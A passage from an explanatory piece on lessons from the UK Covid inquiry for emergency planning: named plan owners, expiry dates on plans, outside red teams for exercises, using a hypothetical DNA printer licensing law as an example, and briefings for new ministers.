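| Does a named person own the plan? | A board shared the work and had not met for most of a year | Name the head of the licensing office and a deputy |
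| When did somebody last revise it? | November 2011 | Print the date on the cover, with an expiry date three years later |

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, suggested the expiry date, and Hallett agreed. It carries less risk than a sunset clause in a law, because officials can still use an expired plan if an emergency comes before they replace it. When officials revise the plan, they also have to reconsider its main assumptions. British officials noted in 2018 and 2019 that the flu strategy needed a "refresh", but Hallett found that this meant only minor changes.

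Outsiders should choose the scenario for an exercise, as with the test of a draft law's wording. Hallett recommends a "red team" of outside experts to challenge the exercise's design. For the DNA printer law, the red team could include a biologist, a customs officer and someone who builds laboratory equipment as a hobby. They should keep the scenario secret until the day of the exercise, or the licensing office will prepare specifically for it.

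A new minister may not know that a plan exists or what is wrong with it. Three health secretaries were responsible for the flu strategy before Covid. Jeremy Hunt, who held the post for nearly six years, did not recall anyone advising him that it needed updating. Hancock was reassured to hear that a board was dealing with the lessons from Cygnus. In their first month, ministers should receive a single page listing each emergency plan, its owner, the date of its last revision and any open recommendations. The owners should update the page every few months, since officials change jobs too.
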